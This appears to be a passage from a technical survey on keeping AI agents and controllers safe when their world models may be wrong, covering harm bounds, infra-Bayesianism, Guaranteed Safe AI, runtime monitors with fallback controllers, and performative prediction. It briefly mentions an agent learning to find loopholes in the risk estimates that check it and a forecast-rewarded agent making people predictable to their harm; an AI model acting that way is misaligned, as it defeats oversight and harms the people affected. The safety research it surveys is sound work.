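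Bengio and colleagues tried this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the machine, so a 5% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple weighted average. The risk limit for a single action also has to be much stricter than the limit for a whole run, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

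Yoshua Bengio has proposed such bounds as part of a wider plan for Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests training the system on an objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, to reduce the risk that it starts to act as an agent. Its estimates of harm could then be used to block dangerous actions proposed by other AI systems. One open problem is that an agent checked this way might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

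### When the true model is not among the candidates

The harm bound requires the true theory to start with a probability above zero, an assumption known as realizability, or a grain of truth. Without it, the agent's belief settles on the least inaccurate theory in the set, by Berk's theorem, and even the most pessimistic theory in the set can underestimate the danger.

Realizability is hard to defend for an agent in the real world, because the agent is a small part of the world it models and cannot hold a complete description of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that Bayesian predictions still have limited loss without realizability, but that existing proofs that an agent will act well require it. The example of the three heaters shows why good predictions may not be enough, since the agent correctly predicted the result of the only action it ever took.

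Imprecise probability relaxes the assumption by letting a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. The agent uses a credal set instead of a single probability distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines a credal set as a closed convex set of distributions, where convex means that the set also contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges an action by its worst average result under any distribution in the set.

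The idea helps explain why many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. A Bayesian who has no reason to favour either colour must give each a 50% chance in both urns, so should not care which urn is used. But if the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour that pays 100 is worth 40 in the worst case, compared with 50 for the known urn.

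In the heated room, the agent could assume only that the loss rate is between 0.1 and 0.3 at each step, whatever the cause. Under that assumption, if it is 20 degrees indoors and 10 outdoors, heater setting 4 brings the room to between 19 and 21 degrees, apart from noise. This is true whether the window is open or shut, even though the agent has no concept of a window. If the room holds medicine that must stay within half a degree of 20, the agent can tell that no setting is safe, because the possible temperatures span two degrees.

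The set still has to contain the true model. If someone opens a second window and the loss rate rises to 0.5, setting 4 leaves the room at 17 degrees. But finding a range that contains the true model is easier than specifying that model exactly.

Learning with such sets is also difficult because an observation can make a worst-case planner abandon its own plan. Suppose two models each give a 50% chance of frost and predict these payoffs.

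| | Frost, action A | Frost, action B | No frost, either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Before the weather is known, a plan to take A in a frost is worth 5 under model 1 and 3 under model 2, so it guarantees 3. A plan to take B in a frost is worth 7 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, so it guarantees only 2, and the agent plans to take A. Once frost arrives, A is worth 0 in the worst case and B is worth 4, so the agent switches to B, although it has learned nothing about which model is right.

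Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020, aims to solve the problem of missing true models and also prevents such reversals. Each member of its sets is a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset b, and the value of a plan with payoff f is

min (λE_μ[f] + b),

where the minimum runs over the members of the set. When an observation rules out a possibility, the average payoff that each model predicted from it moves into the offset. After the frost, model 1 keeps an offset of 5 for the frost-free night that did not happen. Action A is then still worth 5 and 3, B is still worth 7 and 2, and the agent sticks to A. The method also allows ordinary probabilities wherever the agent has grounds for them. It reserves the worst case for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no basis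 for assigning probabilities.

### What caution costs

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. In the main test, one arm pays out 70% of the time and the other pays out 30% of the time. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent did not estimate the probability that it was in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with a fixed estimate of it. The table shows how often a catastrophe happened and the median regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

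| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution prevented most of the catastrophes when the Bayesian agent's estimate was badly wrong, but brought no benefit when that estimate was right. When most worlds were safe, caution lost more than it saved. The Bayesian agent loses about 610 units in a typical risky world, but if only one world in a hundred is risky, this adds only about 6 units to its average loss, while the infra-Bayesian agent typically gives up about 40.

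Every agent had both kinds of world among its candidate models, so the test shows the effect of starting with the wrong probabilities, not of lacking the true model. In another test, the agent knew only that one arm would pay out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. It always chose the second and would have kept doing so no matter how often the first paid out. This behaviour is sensible when an opponent may be setting a trap but wasteful otherwise.

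More data will not always make an overcautious agent less cautious. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour so that the agent could rule out such theories.

Refusing to act can also do harm. Dual-Frontier guarantees only that an agent does no worse on average than its reference. If the reference is to leave the heater at setting 2 and the night is freezing, an agent that waits for better evidence will let the medicine spoil. Worst-case planning makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and a safe alternative sacrifices little. For everyday comfort, where the agent can correct a bad choice at the next step, a weighted average works better.

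### When a simulator's verdict on a policy counts

Developers increasingly use learned world models to test other systems. For example, a video model can generate the traffic around a self-driving car to test whether the car's driving policy would lead to a crash. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results of such tests should not count as evidence until the simulator has passed tests of its own. Engineers can check a conventional simulator's components against physics and recorded data, but they have no recordings of the futures that a generative model generates.

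A model trained on recordings of human drivers learns what follows the actions those drivers took. If a policy under test brakes or swerves in ways that people rarely do, the model's response is a guess. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

They propose five levels, each of which requires all those below it.

| Level | What developers must show | What the verdict is worth |
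|---|---|---|
| L0 | The simulated world looks realistic and stays stable over time | Nothing yet |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different futures | Nothing yet, because the reactions may be unrealistic |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and up to a stated length of simulation, and the simulator detects and refuses anything else | It is valid within those limits |
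| L3 | Failures at and beyond the limits can be traced to the simulator or to the policy | It is still valid only within the limits, but failures outside them are no longer hidden |
| L4 | Results in simulation correlate with results in reality within the limits | It counts as evidence of safety within the limits |

Realistic pictures don't reliably indicate how well a model performs at the higher levels. When Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, the one with better visual quality was worse at following the actions it was given. They also cite a test of path planning for legged robots in which the best video models scored only 0.341 out of 1, although their footage looked convincing.

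The proposal is a set of requirements, and nobody has yet shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. No general method exists for defining the limits at L2 across different kinds of robot. L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce, and the three-heater example suggests that records alone may not separate the simulator's faults from the policy's. Engineers may have to repeat some manoeuvres on a test track.

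A simulator's evaluation of a driving policy is also weaker evidence if the policy learned to drive in the same simulator. Wang and colleagues note that such an evaluation is more valuable when the simulator is independent of the system being tested, since shared data can give both the same blind spot. Even at L4, a strong correlation across many policies does not show which of two nearly equal policies is safer.

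## Monitoring a deployed system and falling back

Conditions can change after a system has passed its tests. Someone may open a second window, or a heater may wear out. A runtime monitor therefore has to keep comparing the model with the world, and the system needs a safe fallback for when they don't match. Some researchers want to combine this monitoring with a mathematical proof of safety, so that the proof applies to the real system as long as the checks pass.

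### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to show mathematically that their systems are safe. In the proposed design, a world model predicts how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

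They argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around these cars once they get used to them, and the test record would then no longer apply.

The guarantee holds only relative to the model. A verifier could use a model that leaves out the window to prove that a room stays between 18 and 22 degrees. The proof would be correct, but the real room could still drop below 18. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it.

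| Level | World model | A possible example for the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A controller trained on old records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network that predicts the temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough probability to models that scientists have written | A program that proposes heat equations and gives each a probability |
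| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited | An equation that heating engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | An equation with a proof that it allows for everything the laws of heat flow permit |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | A rule such as "never send the heater a setting above 6" |

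A level 5 rule concerns only the system's output, so it needs no model but can't guarantee a warm room. Even level 4 leaves gaps because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, what happens also depends on facts that physics alone does not supply, such as the contents of human cells, which affect whether a molecule is toxic. Likewise, you can't tell from the laws of heat flow whether a window is open.

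Developers can combine world models of different levels in one system, such as a strong model of a car's sensors and a weaker one of other drivers. In the proposal's example of a self-driving car, runtime monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has a smaller safety specification to meet, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

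### From a proof to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for turning a model of a physical system into checks on live measurements. These checks are needed because every such model deviates from reality, and a proof about the model applies to the real system only while the two agree. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains how the checks and the proof work together.

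1. Model: describe the controller as a program and the physics as differential equations.
2. Prove: use a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to show that if the modelled system starts a round of control and motion in a safe region, it also ends the round there.
3. Define a match: write down the condition that some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next.
4. Simplify: use algebra, before deployment, to remove the words "some run", so that only arithmetic on measured numbers remains.
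5. Check the controller: before a command takes effect, test whether the controller in the proof could have chosen it. If not, send the fallback controller's command instead.
6. Check the physics: after each step, test whether the model could have produced the new measurement. If not, the proof no longer applies and the fallback controller takes over.

Suppose a medicine store has to stay between 18 and 22 degrees. It is 10 degrees outdoors and the thermometer is exact. The model allows any loss rate between 0.1 and 0.3 at each step, and each unit on the heater still adds half a degree. If the temperature is T and the heater setting is u, the next temperature T⁺ satisfies

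0.7T + 3 + 0.5u ≤ T⁺ ≤ 0.9T + 1 + 0.5u.

This is the check on the physics. For the check on the controller, the lower limit has to be at least 18 and the upper limit at most 22, which gives

30 − 1.4T ≤ u ≤ 42 − 1.8T.

At 20 degrees, settings from 2 to 6 pass. Every temperature between 18 and 22 has at least one passing setting, so a controller that always chooses one keeps the modelled store in range forever.

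An unverified neural network now chooses the settings. At 20 degrees it proposes setting 9, which fails the check because the store could reach 23.5 degrees. The fallback controller sends setting 4 to the heater instead. The check on the physics then accepts any reading from 19 to 21 degrees.

A reading of 18.5 would fail that check even though the medicine is still safe, because it would mean that the loss rate was 0.35, which the proof does not cover. Platzer gives another example of a harmless failure. A proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height assumes, for simplicity, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so a ball that lands at 10 metres per second has to leave the floor at 10. A real ball might leave at 8 and fail both checks, although it stays below its starting height.

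The checks use exact real numbers, which computers cannot process quickly enough. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of proofs that carries the checks over to machine code. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

### Noisy sensors

A real thermometer shows only roughly how warm the store is. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, assume that a sensor's error never exceeds a known limit Δ. The controller must then choose a setting that is safe for every temperature within Δ of the reading. If Δ is 0.3 and the thermometer shows 20, the range of settings that pass narrows from 2–6 to about 2.4–5.5.

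The check on the physics becomes more lenient, because it passes if some pair of true temperatures near the two readings fits the model. After setting 4, it accepts readings from about 18.5 to 21.6 instead of 19 to 21, so the reading of 18.5 that failed with an exact thermometer now just passes.

A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can also miss a slow change. Over n steps, the true value can drift from the model by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, one aircraft measures another's speed, which the model assumes is constant. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the readings are 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.75. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so every neighbouring pair passes.

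Their improved monitor tracks the range of speeds that fit all the readings so far. The first reading puts the speed between 0.40 and 0.60. After the fourth, the range is down to 0.58 to 0.60, but the fifth requires a speed of at least 0.65. No constant speed fits all five readings, so the monitor raises the alarm.

In simulations with exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. In a water tank test with noisy sensors, about 6% of the steps the monitor passed were violations. The theory requires a hard limit on the sensor's error, but bell-curve noise has no such limit, so choosing Δ involves the same trade-off as choosing an alarm threshold.

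### When a fallback can still help

The monitor checks each command before it reaches the heater, so the fallback controller can replace a bad one before it does any harm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the modelled system then stays safe. By contrast, the monitor can detect a fault in the physics only from its effects. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for this case shows that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback controller had taken over at the start of the faulty step, but the measurement that reveals the fault comes at the end of that step.

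Suppose a second open window again raises the loss rate to 0.5, and the store drops from 20 to 17 degrees in one step. By the time the check fails, the medicine is already too cold. Turning the heater up to setting 10 brings the store back to 18.5 degrees in the next step, which may be soon enough. If it were 0 degrees outdoors, the store would fall from 17 to 13.5 degrees even at setting 10.

A useful monitor raises the alarm while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. A car's monitor, for example, has to check that the car can stop before it reaches an obstacle. At 20 metres per second, a car whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor only checks that the car stays a foot away from obstacles, a crash may be unavoidable by the time the check fails.

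Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that uses this idea, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller may do anything that leaves the system in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover. Suppose the car is 65 metres from a stationary obstacle and the monitor looks one second ahead. If the advanced controller keeps the car's speed constant, the car will have 45 metres left and need 40 to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the controller would instead increase the speed by 2 metres per second, the car would have 44 metres left and need 48, so the backup controller brakes at once.

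The monitor only has to predict the advanced controller's behaviour a short time ahead. This partly answers the complaint that short-term guarantees are useless, because the system can renew them at every step. This approach works only if the backup controller can keep the system safe for as long as necessary. For a car, that can mean stopping and staying where it is, but an aircraft's backup controller has to keep it flying.

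Short horizons also limit the harm from errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a guarantee weakens with every step at which the model might be wrong. They suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

The backup controller also relies on a model. On a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and neither choice in the example is safe. A monitor may correctly detect that the road is slippery and still switch to a backup designed for a dry one. Engineers therefore have to check that the backup works under the faults likely to trigger it.

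### Learning with several verified models

A fallback controller keeps a system safe but usually gets little done. If engineers can foresee some of the ways their model might be wrong, an agent can keep working while it finds out which version of the model is right. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a method for this.

1. Prepare several models, each with its own safety proof and its own checks on the controller and the physics.
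2. Allow an action only if it passes the controller check of every remaining model.
3. Choose among the allowed actions by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Observe the result, and discard every model whose check on the physics fails.
5. Return to step 2.

Software helps with the preparation. One program adds a disturbance to a model's equations, and another replaces a fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle. Each also adjusts the controller and the safety proof so that the proof is valid for the new model.

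An agent might have three models of the medicine store, with constant loss rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for zero, one and two open windows. At 20 degrees indoors and 10 outdoors, settings up to 6 are safe under the first model, 2 to 10 under the second, and 6 or higher under the third, so only 6 is safe under all three. The models predict that setting 6 will lead to 22, 20 and 18 degrees respectively, so a single exact reading shows which model is right. If the store stays at 20, the agent keeps the second model and can use any setting from 2 to 10.

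Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the models is accurate. The accurate model never fails the check on its physics, so the agent never discards it, and every action the agent takes has to be safe under it. In a second version, the agent prefers safe actions that can rule out a model. It eventually keeps only the accurate model if, for each wrong model, every state has a safe action that would rule that model out.

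The main experiment simulated cruise control, in which a car must keep its distance from the car ahead. An unknown factor, which changed with each episode, multiplied the effect of the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204 and earned less reward.

In another test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The agent brought back all its models when it moved on to a new part of the task, because a model that was wrong at the intersection could be right at the crosswalk. Fulton and Platzer report that the agent avoided unsafe states but give no detailed figures for this test.

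Both experiments included the true model among the candidates by design. If the true model is missing, the agent may discard every candidate. Every action then satisfies the rule "safe under every remaining model", so the basic algorithm as published would allow any action. A practical version needs an extra rule that switches to the fallback controller when no model is left.

Noise is also a problem because the agent discards a model after one failed check, and even a correct model is likely to fail one by chance over a long run. Later methods by Bengio and colleagues and by Sun and Jadbabaie do not rule out a model after a single bad result, but their guarantees also require the true model to be among the candidates.

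### Moving the difficulty into the model

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that it moves the hard part of the problem into the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantee would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds also criticised the reliance on proofs in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

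Ammann accepts that a guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that a model can be imprecise without being wrong. Let F(s, a) be the set of states that can really follow action a in state s, and let G(s, a) be the set that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

F(s, a) ⊆ G(s, a) for every s and a.

If every state in G is safe, then the state that actually occurs is safe too, even if the model cannot predict which one it will be. For example, a model can be sound if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not the exact temperature.

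Ammann applies this to viruses. Dickson argues that predicting the harm a new virus would do requires simulating the whole human body. Ammann replies that to rule out infection, one could instead check whether any protein in the virus can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it treats everything that might enter a cell as dangerous.

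The medicine store example shows the limits of this reply when a model omits a cause. The model has no variable for windows, but its range of loss rates still covers the effect of one open window. It does not cover two, and the proof does not show that an upper limit of 0.3 is high enough.

Engineers could widen the range of loss rates to include 0.5. At 20 degrees, only setting 6 would then pass the check on the controller, and it could take the store to 22 degrees, where no setting passes. Covering the second window would therefore make the method useless, because no controller could be proven to keep the store within its temperature range. The agent with three models avoids this problem only because it can learn which loss rate applies, and only if that rate then stays the same.

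Sometimes the monitor cannot detect the omitted cause. Suppose an open window lets in damp air that ruins the medicine. The temperature stays in range and every check passes, because neither the model nor the specification includes humidity. For the same reason, widening the margin for heat loss would not help.

Ammann is therefore right that a useful guarantee does not need an exact model. But someone still has to find out whether the model's range is wide enough and whether it includes the variables that matter, and no finite set of observations can prove either. This problem is narrower than predicting the world exactly, but it is still the one Dickson describes.

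Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with monitoring because the monitor can check a definite written limit, such as 0.3. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports this, but it allows for poor estimates of rare accidents, and safety often depends on those estimates.

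According to Ammann, the proposal suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which will end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

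*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, gives two reasons for changing this plan. First, AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools that let AI agents and people write and check formal models and proofs. Second, international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

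The programme still includes runtime monitoring, with tools that check whether observations fit the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety. For physical systems, it describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers how the three behave together. The thesis presents this design as a goal and reports no tests of it.

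The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and an unusually good chance of progress. AI systems are getting better at attacking software. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that software components verified by proof could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much work for large programs, but ARIA expects AI to change that.

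Dickson's objection has less force for software, because a program's rules are already written down, whereas a room's have to be inferred from measurements. The thesis does not give this as a reason for starting with software. But a proof about software still needs a model of what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

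ARIA hopes to extend the methods later to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. It also lists scientific models of the climate and the economy. Because the causes in such systems are often uncertain, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

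## Economic systems, where acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Unlike a heated room, an economic system can change in response to a forecast, because people act on the forecast. If a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers may fill it, and if a central bank forecasts higher inflation, workers may ask for higher wages. Economic systems are also hard to model because their rules change, for instance when a rival opens a shop or a government introduces a tariff, and because experiments are scarce. A country cannot rerun a year with a different interest rate, and a firm that tries out a bad price loses money.

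### The Lucas critique

For much of the twentieth century, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Economists built this relation, the Phillips curve, into their forecasting models, which implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such models could not support conclusions about the effects of policy, however well they forecast.

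The models had the general form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, θ the parameters and ε random shocks. To compare two policies, economists changed x and kept F and θ the same. But F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, so it can change F and θ too.

The Phillips curve shows how this happens. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use a simple version in which only unexpected inflation affects unemployment:

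U = u* − λ(e − eₓ) + noise.

Here U is unemployment, e is inflation and eₓ is the inflation that people expected. Let u* be 6% and λ be 0.5, and suppose that people expect zero inflation and are right on average. Each extra point of inflation in the records then goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that fits a line to these records gets U = 6 − 0.5e and predicts that 4% inflation will reduce unemployment to 4%. This may be right in the first year, but once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 6% while inflation remains at 4%.

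No test on the old records could have exposed this fault, because expected inflation had never varied. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. He pointed out that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947 and often refitted their equations. When recent predictions had all been too high, they lowered the equation's intercept by the average error. These corrections improved the forecasts, but the need for them suggested that the parameters were drifting. If parameters drift at random, a model can predict the next quarter well and still be useless for predicting a policy's long-run effects.

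### Relations that survive a change of policy

One answer to Lucas is to model the things that a policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences, and work out their behaviour from those. His own example is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a fraction k of the long-run income they expect, and estimate that income from what they have earned so far. In a version that Lucas takes from the economist John Muth, an extra dollar of income this year raises spending by

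k(1 − βw),

where β measures how much people value future income and w, between 0 and 1, is higher if changes in income are usually temporary. With k at 0.9 and β at 0.95, people spend 22 cents of the extra dollar if w is 0.8 and 73 cents if w is 0.2.

A tax reform that made changes in income more lasting could therefore more than triple the spending effect without altering anyone's preferences. An agent that had estimated only the 22 cents from past data would badly mispredict the reform's effect, while one that had estimated k, β and w separately could change w and recalculate.

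*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied the same idea to two existing models of the US economy by letting people's expectations respond to the policy. The method assumes that people form their expectations rationally, which is also a structural assumption and may fail while they are still learning about a new policy.

The Lucas critique leaves open how much a given relation will change when policy changes. Keynesian economists questioned whether it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and tried to test whether behaviour had changed when policy did. Lucas accepted that parameters can drift for other reasons, such as new technology.

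### When the data depend on the model

Machine learning has a version of the same problem. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. Two kinds of model then deserve the name "best":

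- A **stable** model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself: θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S). Retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest average loss after people have responded to it: θ_O = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A stable prediction, meaning one that matches the outcome it produces, can differ from the prediction with the lowest squared error. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 60% of the time when the bank predicts a risk of 50%, and each percentage point the bank adds to its prediction raises the real risk by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because the real risk is then also 62.5%. But the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 66.7%, although the real risk is then only 63.3%. The higher prediction pushes more borrowers into default, and outcomes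 are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. An agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts can therefore earn more reward by making people more predictable, even when this harms them.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The loss function's curvature in the parameters is at least γ (strong convexity), and its slope changes with the parameters or the data at a rate of at most β (smoothness). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the borrowers, with squared error, this factor is 0.2, so a bank that starts at 60% moves to 62%, then 62.4%, then 62.48%.

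If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose all drivers take a road when an app predicts it will be clear, and avoid it when the app predicts a jam. Either forecast turns out wrong, so the app switches to the opposite one each time it retrains, and no stable forecast exists.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together if the feedback is weak and the loss function is well behaved. But their framework assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone uses it. The Phillips curve breaks this assumption, because the effect of 4% inflation depends on what people have learned to expect.

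### A seller that confirms its own error

Even a stable model with perfect forecasts can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a seller has no costs and the true demand for its product is 10 − p, where p is the price. The seller's model is

sales = a − 0.5p.

The seller has wrongly fixed the slope at 0.5, so it predicts that raising the price by one loses half a sale, when it actually loses a whole one. It learns only the intercept a. Under this model, revenue is p(a − 0.5p), which is highest when p = a. Each round, the seller charges that price, observes its sales and resets a to fit them. The table starts with a at 5.

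| Round | Price | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Revenue | New value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 18.8 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 23.4 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.13 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Eventually | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 6.67 |

The seller happens to start at the best price, 5, where it earns 25, but it settles at 6.67, where it earns 22.2. Its forecast matches its sales exactly at 6.67, so a monitor that checked only prediction errors would not detect the lower earnings.

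The price settles because the sensitivity is below γ/β, the condition for convergence. Raising a by one lowers the next estimate of a by 0.5, so the sensitivity is 0.5, and γ/β is 1 for squared error. If the seller had fixed the slope at 0.25, the sensitivity would be 1.5 and the price would swing more widely at each step, going from 7 to 9.50, 5.75 and then 11.38, at which nobody would buy.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in practice developers stop retraining when the updates become small enough. A seller following that rule here would stop at the wrong price. The model's forecasts would have no systematic error, so it would be optimal if the loss were forecast error. The seller could detect the mistake only by comparing revenue at this price with revenue at prices it no longer charges.

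Trying another price reveals the error. At 7.67, one unit higher, the model predicts sales of 2.83, but actual sales are 2.33. Lowering the price by one unit also reveals it, with predicted sales of 3.83 and actual sales of 4.33, and raises revenue to 24.6. The seller cannot know beforehand that revenue will rise, because its model predicts that either trial will reduce revenue by 0.5. If sales also varied randomly by about one unit a week, a gap of 0.5 would take about 36 weeks to stand out clearly, but a price change of three units would need only four.

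The seller could have worked out the slope from its first two rounds, where raising the price by 2.5 reduced sales by 2.5, a slope of one. It missed this because it kept refitting only the intercept.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The seller is stuck because its price and its belief support each other. The price is the best one if a is 6.67, and 6.67 is the value of a that best fits the sales at that price. Esponda and Pouzo call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In general, an agent's strategy σ is such an equilibrium if it is optimal given the agent's belief, and the belief gives probability only to the parameter values θ that minimise

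K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) E[log(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))].

Here σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of result y given that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the model's estimate of that probability. This is the measure of misfit from Berk's theorem, weighted by the agent's choices, so the model's fit at prices the seller never charges does not count. With several agents, each agent's strategy and belief must meet these conditions, given what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

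The government with the Phillips curve can also get stuck in one. Suppose it wants to minimise U² + e², where U is unemployment and e is inflation, and the public correctly expects whatever inflation it aims for. In equilibrium, it accepts 3% inflation and has 6% unemployment, because its fitted line, U = 7.5 − 0.5e, predicts that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 7.5%. In fact, it could have 6% unemployment with no inflation.

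A short trial would not show this government that its model is false. If it cut inflation to zero without warning, people would still expect 3%, and unemployment would rise to 7.5%, just as the model predicts. Unemployment would return to 6% only once people expected zero inflation. When people learn, a trial has to last long enough for them to adjust.

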